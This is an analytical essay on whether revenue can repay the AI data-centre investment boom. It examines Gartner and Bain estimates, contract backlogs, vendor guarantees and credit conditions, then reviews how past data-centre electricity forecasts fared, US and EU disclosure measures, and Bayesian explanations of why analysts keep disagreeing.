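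The $3.6 trillion depends on how much of what customers pay for AI reaches the data centres. Gartner expects sales of AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and attributes no more than 30% to the infrastructure. The $4.4 trillion is presumably revenue for 2030 alone, since 30% of it is only $1.3 trillion, far less than $3.6 trillion. At a 30% share, $3.6 trillion implies total sales of about $12 trillion over the whole period, and owners would need 71% of that to reach $8.5 trillion.

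The 30% cap is harder to apply to companies that own data centres and sell the products that run in them. If a customer pays Microsoft $100 for an AI product, the cap assigns at most $30 to Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft also receives the other $70, but has to pay programmers and sales staff out of it.

Timing probably matters more. Gartner expects capital spending to total $7.5 trillion in 2025–2030, with $6 trillion of it after 2026. An owner who installs chips in 2030 cannot recover their cost by the end of that year, but doesn't need to if the chips will run until 2035. Yet the $8.5 trillion appears to include the full cost of everything built by 2030.

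A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and two-thirds of it goes on computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and the other assets last 20, owners will have used up only about $2.7 trillion of their assets by the end of 2030. A 12% return on the money still tied up adds about $1.6 trillion. If the equipment lasts only three years, the two amounts are about $3.6 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

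| Method | Revenue needed through 2030 | Gap if owners receive $3.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's estimate | $8.5 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| Only assets used up by 2030, three-year equipment life | $5.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Only assets used up by 2030, five-year equipment life | $4.3 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

The costs of power and staff would widen both of the smaller gaps. Owners would still fall short under Gartner's own revenue forecast, but by far less than $4.9 trillion. Gartner expects them to reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so the investment could pay off late even under its forecast.

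### Bain's $6 trillion a year

Bain advises companies on technology and strategy. Its report, Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026), argues that AI has to create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity. The calculation behind the title is simple, as Dina (2026) explains in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. Bain expects AI infrastructure spending to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capital spending is about 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers:

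$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.25 = $6 trillion a year

Bain then estimates where the revenue could come from.

| Source of revenue in 2031 | Bain's estimate |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $0.2–0.4 trillion |
| Business uses such as software development and customer service | $1.0–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots with advertising that replace much of web search | $0.1–0.2 trillion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $0.4 trillion |
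| Simulations and robots | $0.9 trillion |
| Total | $2.6–3.3 trillion |

The first two rows cover existing products, which would bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion. Even with the other three rows, $2.7–3.4 trillion is missing. Bain suggests that products that don't exist yet, such as AI-designed materials for batteries, could help fill the gap.

The answer depends heavily on the 25% ratio. If capital spending were 50% of revenue, the industry would need $3 trillion a year in revenue, which the sources Bain names would roughly cover. Companies often accept a high ratio while they are growing fast. A mature industry would find that ratio harder to sustain, because the other half of its revenue would have to cover power, staff, research and profit.

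*AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) says that Gartner and Bain reach very similar conclusions. But the two firms expect very different revenue. Gartner's forecast of $4.4 trillion for 2030 is at least 33% higher than the total from the revenue sources Bain names for 2031. With Gartner's revenue and Bain's 25% ratio of capital spending to revenue, the industry could afford to invest $1.1 trillion a year. The firms' apparent agreement therefore isn't independent confirmation of the size of the shortfall.

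### The bulls' replies

Bulls reply that revenue is growing fast enough to catch up. By one calculation, revenue would have to rise from roughly $150 billion to $1.35 trillion in five years, or 55% a year. *The 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, a post on the venture capitalist Tunguz's blog, includes this calculation and the current growth rates of the three largest cloud businesses. Those rates would lead to very different totals if they lasted for five years.

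| Annual growth | Whose current rate | $150 billion after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | AWS | $0.72 trillion |
| 43% | Microsoft's Azure | $0.90 trillion |
| 55% | Rate needed | $1.35 trillion |
| 82% | Google Cloud | $3.0 trillion |

The post notes that growth is accelerating, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes AI demand in October's results as "hot". When capacity is short, cloud companies can sell more only by adding capacity, so their growth could speed up further as data centres open. But growth usually slows as a business gets larger. Cloud revenue also includes sales of ordinary computing, and payments that AI developers make with investors' money. Those payments are real income for the cloud company, but they may end if investors stop funding the developers before the developers have enough customers.

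Bulls also reply that much of AI's value never appears as AI revenue. Meta accounts for about 19% of the four companies' planned spending and earns most of its money from advertising. If AI helps it choose better advertisements, the gain appears in advertising sales, not in a count of AI subscriptions and cloud services. A company that uses AI to write its own software may cut its costs without reporting any extra revenue. This weakens comparisons like Gartner's and Bain's, but outsiders can't verify the bulls' estimate of the hidden value because they can't tell how much a company would have earned without AI.

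Bulls also argue that the value will take time to arrive. Van Nieuwerburgh cites economic research finding that new technologies often need large investments in physical infrastructure before they raise productivity. The projected American build-out is a larger share of GDP than the railway boom was, and railways carried traffic for generations.

A gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $41 billion, of which only $13 billion goes on assets that last for decades. Most of the equipment bought in 2026 will need replacing by the early 2030s. If demand does not arrive until 2034, it will help the owners of the buildings and power connections but do little for whoever paid for the first set of chips. A company that bought those chips could still benefit if its early spending won customers who stayed.

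### Are signed contracts better evidence?

Contracted backlog, which companies report as "remaining performance obligations", is revenue that customers have signed for but the seller has not yet earned. Like other binding contracts, it is better evidence of demand than capital spending, but its reliability depends on the buyer's finances and the terms on which the buyer can exit the contract.

A few AI companies account for much of the backlog at the newer developers. SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion to deliver on those contracts and has not completed a single data centre, according to Parekh. Microsoft and Anthropic make up about 85% of the contracts at the London start-up Nscale.

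A backlog concentrated in a few customers is riskier than one with the same expected loss spread across many. If a hundred equally small customers each have a 10% chance of failing, independently, the seller will probably lose about a tenth of its revenue. If the seller has only one customer, with the same 10% chance of failing, the expected loss is the same, but the seller loses either nothing or everything. The large AI developers are also likely to run into financial trouble together, since they compete for the same customers and investors. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and generally rely on the hyperscalers' credit to get computing.

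Nscale's contract with Anthropic shows why the exit terms matter. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August 2026 and plans nearly 500,000. Bryant reports that the $44.6 billion contract gives the company "only limited relief" for supply-chain delays. If Nscale missed its deadlines and Anthropic left, the contract would disappear from the backlog even if Anthropic still needed as much computing. In October, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had withdrawn as the main customer for Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid may not supply power until the 2030s. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft was unchanged.

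A seller's leases can also last longer than its customers' contracts. CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods. If a customer signs for five years, CoreWeave has to find someone else for the remaining ten years of a 15-year lease. Some investors compare this to WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented out desks for short periods, but CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

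Meta used an unusual contract to finance Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the arrangement:

- Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost.

- Meta agreed to five successive four-year leases, beginning in 2029, and can leave parts of the site at each renewal.

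- If Meta leaves, the owners sell the asset, and Meta pays the difference if the price falls below a guaranteed minimum.

The guarantee protects lenders much as a 20-year lease would, so the contract is strong evidence that Meta will pay. It is weaker evidence that Meta will need the computing in 2040, because Meta paid extra for the right to leave. The venture borrowed at 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

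Under current accounting rules, neither the future leases nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that the hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that is not on their balance sheets. Capital spending therefore understates what they have committed to pay.

### When suppliers back their customers

Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to SB Energy, according to 卜's Wallstreetcn article *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. Nvidia and OpenAI have also backed SB Energy. The guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow and build, which gives OpenAI somewhere to run its models and Nvidia somewhere to sell its chips.

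Suppliers in many industries help their customers borrow, and such deals don't mean the demand is false. OpenAI has to run something on the chips, and Nvidia would lose money if OpenAI failed to pay. Nvidia also knows more than most lenders about who wants its chips, so its willingness to take the risk is some evidence of demand.

But the guarantee suggests that lenders wanted more security than OpenAI could offer alone, and Nvidia has reasons to support a project that an independent lender might refuse. Suppose an AI campus costs $41 billion, of which $23 billion goes to Nvidia at a 60% profit margin. Nvidia earns about $14 billion at once, so it could accept a large risk of having to pay on the guarantee later. An outside lender earns only interest, so it would need much more confidence in the customer.

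If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantee just as OpenAI, one of its most important customers, was buying less from it. Other AI companies might be cutting their orders at the same time. An investor who counts SB Energy's backlog, OpenAI's plans and Nvidia's expected sales as three separate signs of demand is largely counting OpenAI's expected growth three times.

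### Lenders became more cautious

In autumn 2026, some companies found it much harder to borrow for AI data centres. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, a drop of 80%, according to Parekh. A few large deals can dominate a month's total, so the two figures could exaggerate the change. Other signs point the same way, however:

- One of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell so far that its yield passed 15%. Bond prices implied a chance of more than 60% that the company would miss its obligations. Its chief executive called the market's reaction irrational.

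- SB Energy put its plan to sell shares, at a valuation of $50 billion, on hold.

- Nebius had raised perhaps 20% of the money it needed for its planned 5 GW.

Higher interest rates raise the revenue each gigawatt has to earn. If a builder borrows the whole $41 billion and the equipment lasts five years, the annual cost is about $7.9 billion at the 6.58% that the Hyperion venture pays, and about $10.4 billion, or 31% more, at 15%. A campus that makes sense for Meta can therefore lose money for a neocloud with the same chips and customers. Gartner predicts that cost pressures will force more than 80% of neoclouds to give up their independence by 2030.

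Losses could spread beyond the builders. Structures like Hyperion's have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold roughly half of it, according to 许's summary of an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. Where debt covers 90% of a project's value, a 10% fall in that value wipes out the owners' share, and lenders bear any further loss. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say that the build-out threatens the financial system, and asks for better disclosure of who holds the debt.

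Bears see the tighter credit as a sign that lenders have stopped believing the revenue forecasts. *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that money will not be what derails AI. The hyperscalers' spending plans support that view so far, since at the end of October the four largest still planned to spend $720–740 billion for 2026. But they depend on developers and neoclouds for some of their capacity, so tighter credit could affect them later.

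Lenders' caution doesn't directly measure demand for AI, because lenders also worry about construction delays, local opposition and whether borrowers can finish their projects. Tighter credit could improve returns for companies that have already built data centres. If neoclouds cancel projects while use of AI keeps growing, less new capacity will open in 2027 and 2028, and the owners of working chips will be able to charge more.

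## How well have earlier forecasts done?

Lenders who finance a data centre for 15 or 20 years rely on forecasts that nobody can check until much later, but they can look at how older forecasts turned out. In the late 1990s, forecasters greatly overestimated how much electricity and network capacity the internet would need. Since 2016, several careful forecasts of data-centre demand have been too low.

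### Forecasts that were too high

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the United States would have to burn more coal to power the internet. They thought it reasonable to project that "half of the electric grid" would serve the digital economy within a decade. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review for an international energy-efficiency programme, reports that US data centres more than doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2008 but reached only about 2% of the national total, and that coal plants now generate about a third of what they did in 1999.

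Huber and Mills also counted personal computers and networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But their claim fails on that wider definition too. According to Koomey's *New report out today* (2026), which introduces a regulators' guide to data-centre forecasts, all computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, a quarter of a century after their claim.

Researchers at the time knew very little about the internet's electricity use. In 2004, Koomey and others published an estimate of 136 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte of data sent, partly to counter the exaggerated Forbes claim. Their estimate was also much too high. A 2011 study arrived at 0.0064 kilowatt-hours, about 20,000 times less. Kamiya and Coroamă attribute a factor of roughly ten to better equipment and the rest to differences in method.

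Claims about internet traffic did more financial damage. In the late 1990s, telecoms executives and a US Department of Commerce report said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year, apart from a burst of faster growth in 1995 and 1996. The two rates soon lead to very different totals:

doubling every 100 days for three years: 2^(1,095 ÷ 100) ≈ 2,000-fold growth

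doubling every year for three years: 2^3 = 8-fold growth

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than their customers could use, and many went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. If traffic kept doubling every year, it would take 11 years to grow 2,000-fold. A company that built for that much growth in three years could be right that its network would eventually fill up, but be unable to pay its debts because the traffic would come eight years later than it had planned.

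The Washington Public Power Supply System relied on forecasts that electricity demand would keep growing at 7% a year when it started building five nuclear plants. It finished only one. Demand doubles in about ten years at 7% growth, but rises by only 22% in that time at 2%. Nuclear plants take so long to build that the utility had to commit to them before it knew whether growth would continue.

Another round of overestimates began in 2015, when Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that the world's data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, or nearly 8,000 TWh in their worst case. They multiplied expected internet traffic by the electricity needed per unit of traffic. The Shift Project, a French think tank, adapted their model in 2019 to estimate the emissions from streaming video. It also confused bits with bytes, which introduced an eightfold error, and its estimate was about 100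 times too high overall. Newspapers in several countries repeated the result.

In 2020, Andrae cut the forecast for 2030 to 974 TWh, close to the 950 TWh that the IEA now projects. The match is probably a coincidence, since Andrae published the revision two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2016, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected US data centres' electricity use to grow by only 4% between 2014 and 2020, according to Mytton and Ashtine's review, *Sources of data center energy estimates*. Use had been nearly flat because companies were moving work from their own server rooms to more efficient cloud data centres.

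Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) forecast that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, up from an estimated 70 TWh in 2014. Koomey puts their share of US electricity in 2020 at about 2%, or about 78 TWh, so the forecast was only slightly low. But LBNL later cut its estimate for 2014 to 58 TWh, the figure it gave when announcing its 2024 report. On these numbers, use grew by about a third between 2014 and 2020, rather than the 4% forecast. LBNL had overestimated the starting point and underestimated the growth, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

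The forecast also benefited from ending in 2020, because by 2023 data centres' share of US electricity had more than doubled, to 4.4%. In 2020, Masanet and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2016 study, projected that the world's data centres would use 210 TWh in 2023, up from 205 TWh in 2018. Kamiya and Coroamă estimated that data centres used 300–380 TWh in 2023, 43–81% more than projected.

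BloombergNEF's recent forecasts have also been too low. By its own count, US capacity topped 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast, which implies a forecast of about 40.5 GW. Utility Dive reports that capacity exceeded the forecast in nearly every region. The gap was largest in Texas, which had 8.9 GW instead of the expected 7.4 GW. If these forecasts come from the edition BloombergNEF published in December 2025, the firm mostly underestimated what developers had already built.

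The firm has raised its long-range figures much more. In April 2025, it expected about 78 GW of US capacity in 2035. The later editions gave the following figures. Those for December are calculated from the percentage increases that the firm announced in July.

| Edition | US capacity in 2030 | US capacity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | About 78 GW |
| December 2025 | About 78 GW | About 106 GW |
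| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW |

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 rose by 36% and then by 83%, to about two and a half times its level fifteen months earlier. Under the latest forecast, the capacity it first expected in 2035 would arrive in 2028 if growth is steady between 2025 and 2030.

The error for 2025 accounts for only a small part of BloombergNEF's latest revision, which raised its forecast for 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW. If the firm had corrected its 2025 figure and kept the same growth rate, the forecast would have risen to about 123 GW. The other 71 GW comes from expecting faster growth. BloombergNEF added about 100 GW of projects to its database in a year, and it now lists more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt, a size its analysts had considered large a year earlier. Most of the newly announced capacity is at an early stage, so the 2025 result does not show that 194 GW is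 a better forecast than 106 GW.

Some other forecasts from the same period were too low and others too high. Hyperscalers have spent more than Morgan Stanley expected, while ERCOT found that new data centres drew about half of the power they had requested. Developers can build more capacity than analysts expect and still use less of each connection than they requested.

### Which methods have done better?

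Mytton and Ashtine examined 258 estimates of data centres' electricity use from 46 publications dated 2007 to 2021, and traced the 676 sources behind them. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed. Another 11% had broken web links, and the publications described 10% too vaguely to find.

Many publications also relied on the same few sources. About 43% cited IDC, the market-research firm that supplies LBNL's shipment figures, and 30% cited the network-equipment maker Cisco. One widely cited 2018 paper used IDC's data and drew on LBNL's 2016 study, which used the same data and cited a 2014 paper that also used them. If IDC had miscounted servers, all three estimates could have been wrong in the same direction and still appeared to confirm one another.

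Mytton and Ashtine did not try to decide which estimates were most accurate. Kamiya and Coroamă went further by grading the methods of more than 100 publications, nearly half of which had appeared since January 2024. Projections for 2030 ranged from a little over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. The range was also wide for 2023, which had already ended when they wrote.

| Method | Estimates of world use in 2023 | Average |
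|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, usually from internet traffic | Under 200 to about 2,000 TWh | 790 TWh |
| Counting equipment and its power use | 210–500 TWh | About 390 TWh |
| A mixture of methods | 255–525 TWh | About 365 TWh |
| Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate | 300–380 TWh | – |

Studies that counted equipment did better mainly because traffic is a poor guide to electricity use. Streaming a film moves a lot of data but takes little computing, whereas training an AI model can take months of computing with little outside traffic. When people stayed home during the pandemic in 2020, traffic on telecoms networks jumped, but operators such as Telefónica used hardly any more energy. Extrapolations also depend on guesses about efficiency. Andrae and Edler assumed, without explaining why, that efficiency would improve by at most 5% a year from 2022.

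Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the length of the forecasts, though. Mytton and Ashtine found that studies based on equipment mostly estimate past years and look only a few years ahead, while extrapolations often run for a decade or more. Even a three-year forecast by Masanet and colleagues, based on equipment data, missed the rise that began after 2018. Equipment counts cover past purchases, so forecasters still have to guess what companies will buy next.

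Nor could Kamiya and Coroamă compare the estimates with a measured total, because none exists. The nearest they came was to add up what companies disclose. Sixty large operators used 320 TWh in 2023, of which about 200 TWh went to data centres. Few companies report that share, so Kamiya and Coroamă estimated much of it. They then assumed that the 60 operators made up 70–90% of the cloud and leasing markets:

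200 TWh ÷ 0.9 to 200 TWh ÷ 0.7 ≈ 220–285 TWh

Adding 71 TWh for companies' own data centres and 10–20 TWh for other sites gives 300–380 TWh. The 71 TWh is Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2018, assumed unchanged since, so this check depends partly on one of the models under review.

Kamiya and Coroamă found that a study's quality had little to do with whether its authors worked in industry, universities or government. They rated the work of SemiAnalysis among the best. But most of the recent reports from consultancies and investment banks either extrapolated or disclosed too little to grade.

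Kamiya and Coroamă's own forecast may already be out of date. In March 2025, they expected AI to use 200–400 TWh worldwide in 2030, and tested higher figures against the cost of chips. Using 100 TWh a year takes an average of 11.4 GW. If each chip draws a kilowatt and costs $30,000:

11.4 million chips × $30,000 ≈ $340 billion

Kamiya and Coroamă reasoned that 700–900 TWh would require more than $2 trillion of chips by 2030, which they considered unrealistic. But the five hyperscalers' capital spending should exceed $1.2 trillion across 2025 and 2026. If two-thirds of it goes on computing equipment, the companies will have spent $800 billion with four years left. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of US data centres' electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh before cooling, which is nearly the top of Kamiya and Coroamă's range for the whole world. Both figures are projections,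 but they cast doubt on a limit that seemed safe in early 2025.

### The past is uncertain too

Forecasts of US data centres' electricity use are hard to check because most of the "actual" figures are also estimates. No full inventory of US data centres exists. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy-statistics agency, says that no source comprehensively measures their electricity use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

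LBNL has already slightly lowered some of its estimates for past years. Its 2024 report put US data-centre electricity use in 2023 at 176 TWh. Smith and colleagues' 2026 update gives 192 TWh for 2024, after growth of 14%, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. They had no new meter readings, and made the change mainly because newer data showed fewer GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 and because they now assume that inference servers run at lower loads.

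The revision also raises the growth that the forecast requires. The 192 TWh for 2024 is at the bottom of the range in LBNL's earlier report, but the new central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of that report's range. Consumption would have to grow by about 25% a year between 2024 and 2028 to reach it.

Estimates for AI alone differ much more. Goldman Sachs put AI's worldwide electricity consumption in 2023 at 12 TWh and Gartner put it at 195 TWh, although Gartner did not disclose its method. Errors can also spread from one study to another. Kamiya and Coroamă think the IEA's 2024 forecast for AI was too low because its analysts mistook another researcher's estimate of annual growth for total consumption.

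Estimates of actual capacity can differ by more than the forecast error they are used to measure. BloombergNEF forecast about 40.5 GW for 2025. Actual capacity was 16% higher by the firm's own count of 47 GW, but 59% higher by 451 Research's count of 64.4 GW. Much of the gap between the two counts may come from different definitions.

By adding up individual sites, a Harvard-led team estimated that 403 US data centres use about 82 TWh a year, as Fortune reported in *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). That is less than half of LBNL's national figure for 2024, but the team's total omits many sites, so it neither supports nor contradicts the larger estimate.

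Ireland has much better data. Its statistics office uses meter readings from the network operator. According to Mytton and Ashtine, these show that data centres' electricity consumption rose by 144% between 2015 and 2020, to 3.0 TWh. Forecasters there can compare their models with a measured total. But forecasters can't infer much about the United States from a small country with an unusual concentration of cloud data centres.

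### What operators have to disclose

The European Union requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy performance publicly every year. By contrast, the US had no binding federal energy standards for the operation of private data centres in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

The EIA's early attempts to collect data mostly failed. It approached 50 facilities for a pilot study published in 2021 and got nine usable responses. In 2024, it began a survey of cryptocurrency mines under an emergency procedure. An industry association and a Bitcoin company sued, a federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to end it and destroy the data.

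In March 2026, the agency tried again with three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and planned to ask each about at least one data centre, so a company that runs 20 sites could answer for only one (EIA, 2026). In a reply to two senators, published in April, the agency said it planned a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

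Several broader measures followed in the autumn. On 27 November, the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The version the Senate passed requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to Edwards' *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a register of large electricity users.

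Another bill would require large data centres to disclose their water use as well as their power use, and would fine operators up to $1 million a day if they fail to report or mislead the government (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*).

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres above 500 kW of IT power | Energy performance, every year | In force |
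| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | US utilities | Electricity sold to data centres | Signed into law |
| Large-load register | US utilities | Customers using 50 MW or more | Approved by FERC |
| EIA annual survey | US data centres of 1 MW or more | Energy use, physical and operating characteristics | Proposed for 2027 |
| Data Center Oversight Act | US data-centre operators | Ownership, energy and water use, costs that may fall on other customers | Introduced in Congress |

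The EIA survey would do most to improve the historical record. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, at a total cost of about $1.2 million. The first survey, in 2027, would cover consumption in 2026. But the agency has not said in its public notice whether companies would have to answer. The earlier pilot got nine responses, which suggests that a requirement would make a big difference. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. A second comment period and a White House review follow, so approval before spring is unlikely.

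Even if the survey succeeds, the EIA would publish only totals, so outsiders could not use it to check individual companies or sites. The new reports from utilities will miss electricity that data centres generate for themselves, and this gap will widen if on-site power spreads as SemiAnalysis expects. None of the US measures would show how many chips are waiting in warehouses or how heavily the installed ones are used.

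### What the record can teach

The failed forecasts come from fewer independent cases than their number suggests. The claims about coal and internet traffic came from the same boom. The Shift Project reused Andrae and Edler's model, and some of the same people worked on the low forecasts of 2016 and 2020. That leaves about four separate episodes: nuclear power in the 1970s, the internet in the 1990s, cloud computing in the 2010s and AI. Forecasts were too high in the first two, while in the third some were too high and others too low. For AI, several have been too low so far. Four cases are too few to estimate how likely today's forecasts are to be too high.

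The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample. Huber and Mills's claim is famous because it was so wrong, while a forecast that missed by 5% attracts little attention. Koomey warns regulators that people have long overestimated the energy that information technology uses, and that this is well documented. That record is a good reason to check the assumptions behind a high forecast, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict US data centres' energy use after 2020.

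The technology was also different each time, and some of the savings that kept consumption flat in the 2010s are hard to repeat. A company can move its work out of an inefficient server room only once. Better cooling also helped, but LBNL puts the PUE of US facilities serving AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating cooling and all other overheads would cut those facilities' consumption by less than 13%. Large future savings would have to come from chips and software. Both keep improving quickly, but buyers may use the gains to run more AI.

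Past errors are a useful guide to how uncertain a forecast is. Consumption in 2023 was 43–81% above a careful projection made three years earlier. LBNL's range for 2030 extends only 30% above its central estimate and 20% below it, so consumption could plausibly fall outside that range. Projections for 2035 are even less certain. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against forecasting more than five years ahead, but a utility that needs over ten years to build a transmission line has to plan for 2035.

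## Why do informed analysts keep disagreeing, and what would make their forecasts testable?

Bulls and bears read one another's work and share much of their data, so we might expect their views to converge. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same beliefs and then learn different things, their estimates of an event's probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

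Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither person knows how many tosses the other made, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. Each person revises, announces a new estimate, learns from the other's revision and revises again. Aumann's result implies that this continues until they agree.

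Analysts of the AI build-out don't meet these conditions. They start with different beliefs. Someone who watched telecoms companies go bankrupt in 2002 will probably think a glut is more likely than someone who underestimated AI in 2023 does. They also rarely state probabilities. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW of US capacity in 2030, but a reader can't tell from that number whether the firm gives 150 GW a 5% or a 30% chance.

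Aumann's result also requires the two people to believe each other's stated estimates, and an analyst who suspects a rival of shading figures to please customers won't believe that rival's estimates. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including common knowledge that both people update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An optimist who thinks that pessimists ignore good news can't assume that they update this way.

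### Five years of weak evidence

Even analysts who agree on what the evidence means can stay far apart if the evidence is weak. Suppose a bull gives an 80% chance that AI revenue will repay the build-out, and a bear gives it 20%. Each year brings one piece of news that is 1.1 times likelier if the bull is right. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

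new odds = old odds × 1.1

The bull starts with odds of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, and the bear with 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Five years of news multiply both by 1.1^5, or about 1.61:

bull: 4 × 1.61 = 6.44, which is a probability of 87%

bear: 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.40, which is a probability of 29%

All five pieces of news favoured the bull, but the gap narrowed only from 60 percentage points to 58. The bear would need 15 such years to reach 50%. Stronger evidence would narrow the gap much faster.

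| How much likelier each signal is if the bull is right | Bull after five signals | Bear after five signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 87% | 29% |
| 1.5 times | 97% | 65% |
| 2 times | 99% | 89% |
| 3 times | 99.9% | 98% |

Real news is rarely so one-sided. A ratio of 1.1 could mean that good news arrives in 55% of years if the bull is right and in 50% if the bear is. A year of bad news would then multiply the odds that the bull is right by 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. If the bull is right, the most likely five-year record is three good years and two bad ones. After that record, the bull would put the probability that the bull is right at 81%, and the bear would put it at 21%.

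Much of the evidence on data-centre demand does little to show which forecast is right. For example, data centres are almost as likely to be full when demand is slightly above capacity as when it is three times as high.

### When the same news drives people apart

The bull and bear above agreed on which way each signal pointed. Suppose instead that they disagree, and that the bull takes reports of chips in storage as a sign of confidence while the bear takes them as a sign of panic buying. The bull thinks each report is 1.1 times as likely if the build-out will pay as if it won't, and the bear thinks the reverse. After five such reports, the bull has multiplied the odds that the build-out will pay by 1.61, and the bear has divided them by 1.61.

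| | Bull | Bear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| After five signals that both read the same way | 87% | 29% | 58 points |
| After five signals that they read in opposite ways | 87% | 13% | 73 points |

Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or ignored any news. Even unlimited data may not show them what the reports mean, according to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016). In the standard model, people know how often each signal appears under each hypothesis, so they can identify the truth from the signals' long-run frequency. Acemoglu and colleagues found that if people are even slightly unsure of those frequencies, a large disagreement can remain permanently.

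Suppose the bull and the bear both follow quarterly company reports for so long that they know exactly what share of quarters bring good news. The bull expects about 60% if the build-out will pay off and 40% if it won't. The bear thinks companies make their results sound better than they are, so he expects 70% and 50% instead. In either case, each is 99% sure that the true share will be within two percentage points of the figure he expects, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over every share from zero to 100%.

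A share inside one of these four-point bands is then far likelier under the matching hypothesis than under the other:

(0.99 ÷ 0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 0.01 = 2,476 times likelier

| Long-run share of good quarters | Bull ends at | Bear ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 20% |
| 70% | 80% | 99.8% |

The bull and the bear are each 99% sure beforehand that the data will settle the question. But if the share turns out to be 60%, the bull sees what they expected from a successful build-out. The bear expected 50% or 70%, so 60% is equally surprising whether the build-out succeeds or fails, and the bear learns nothing. More data wouldn't help, because both already know the share. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains of a similar example that whenever one person finds the signals informative, that person knows the other does not.

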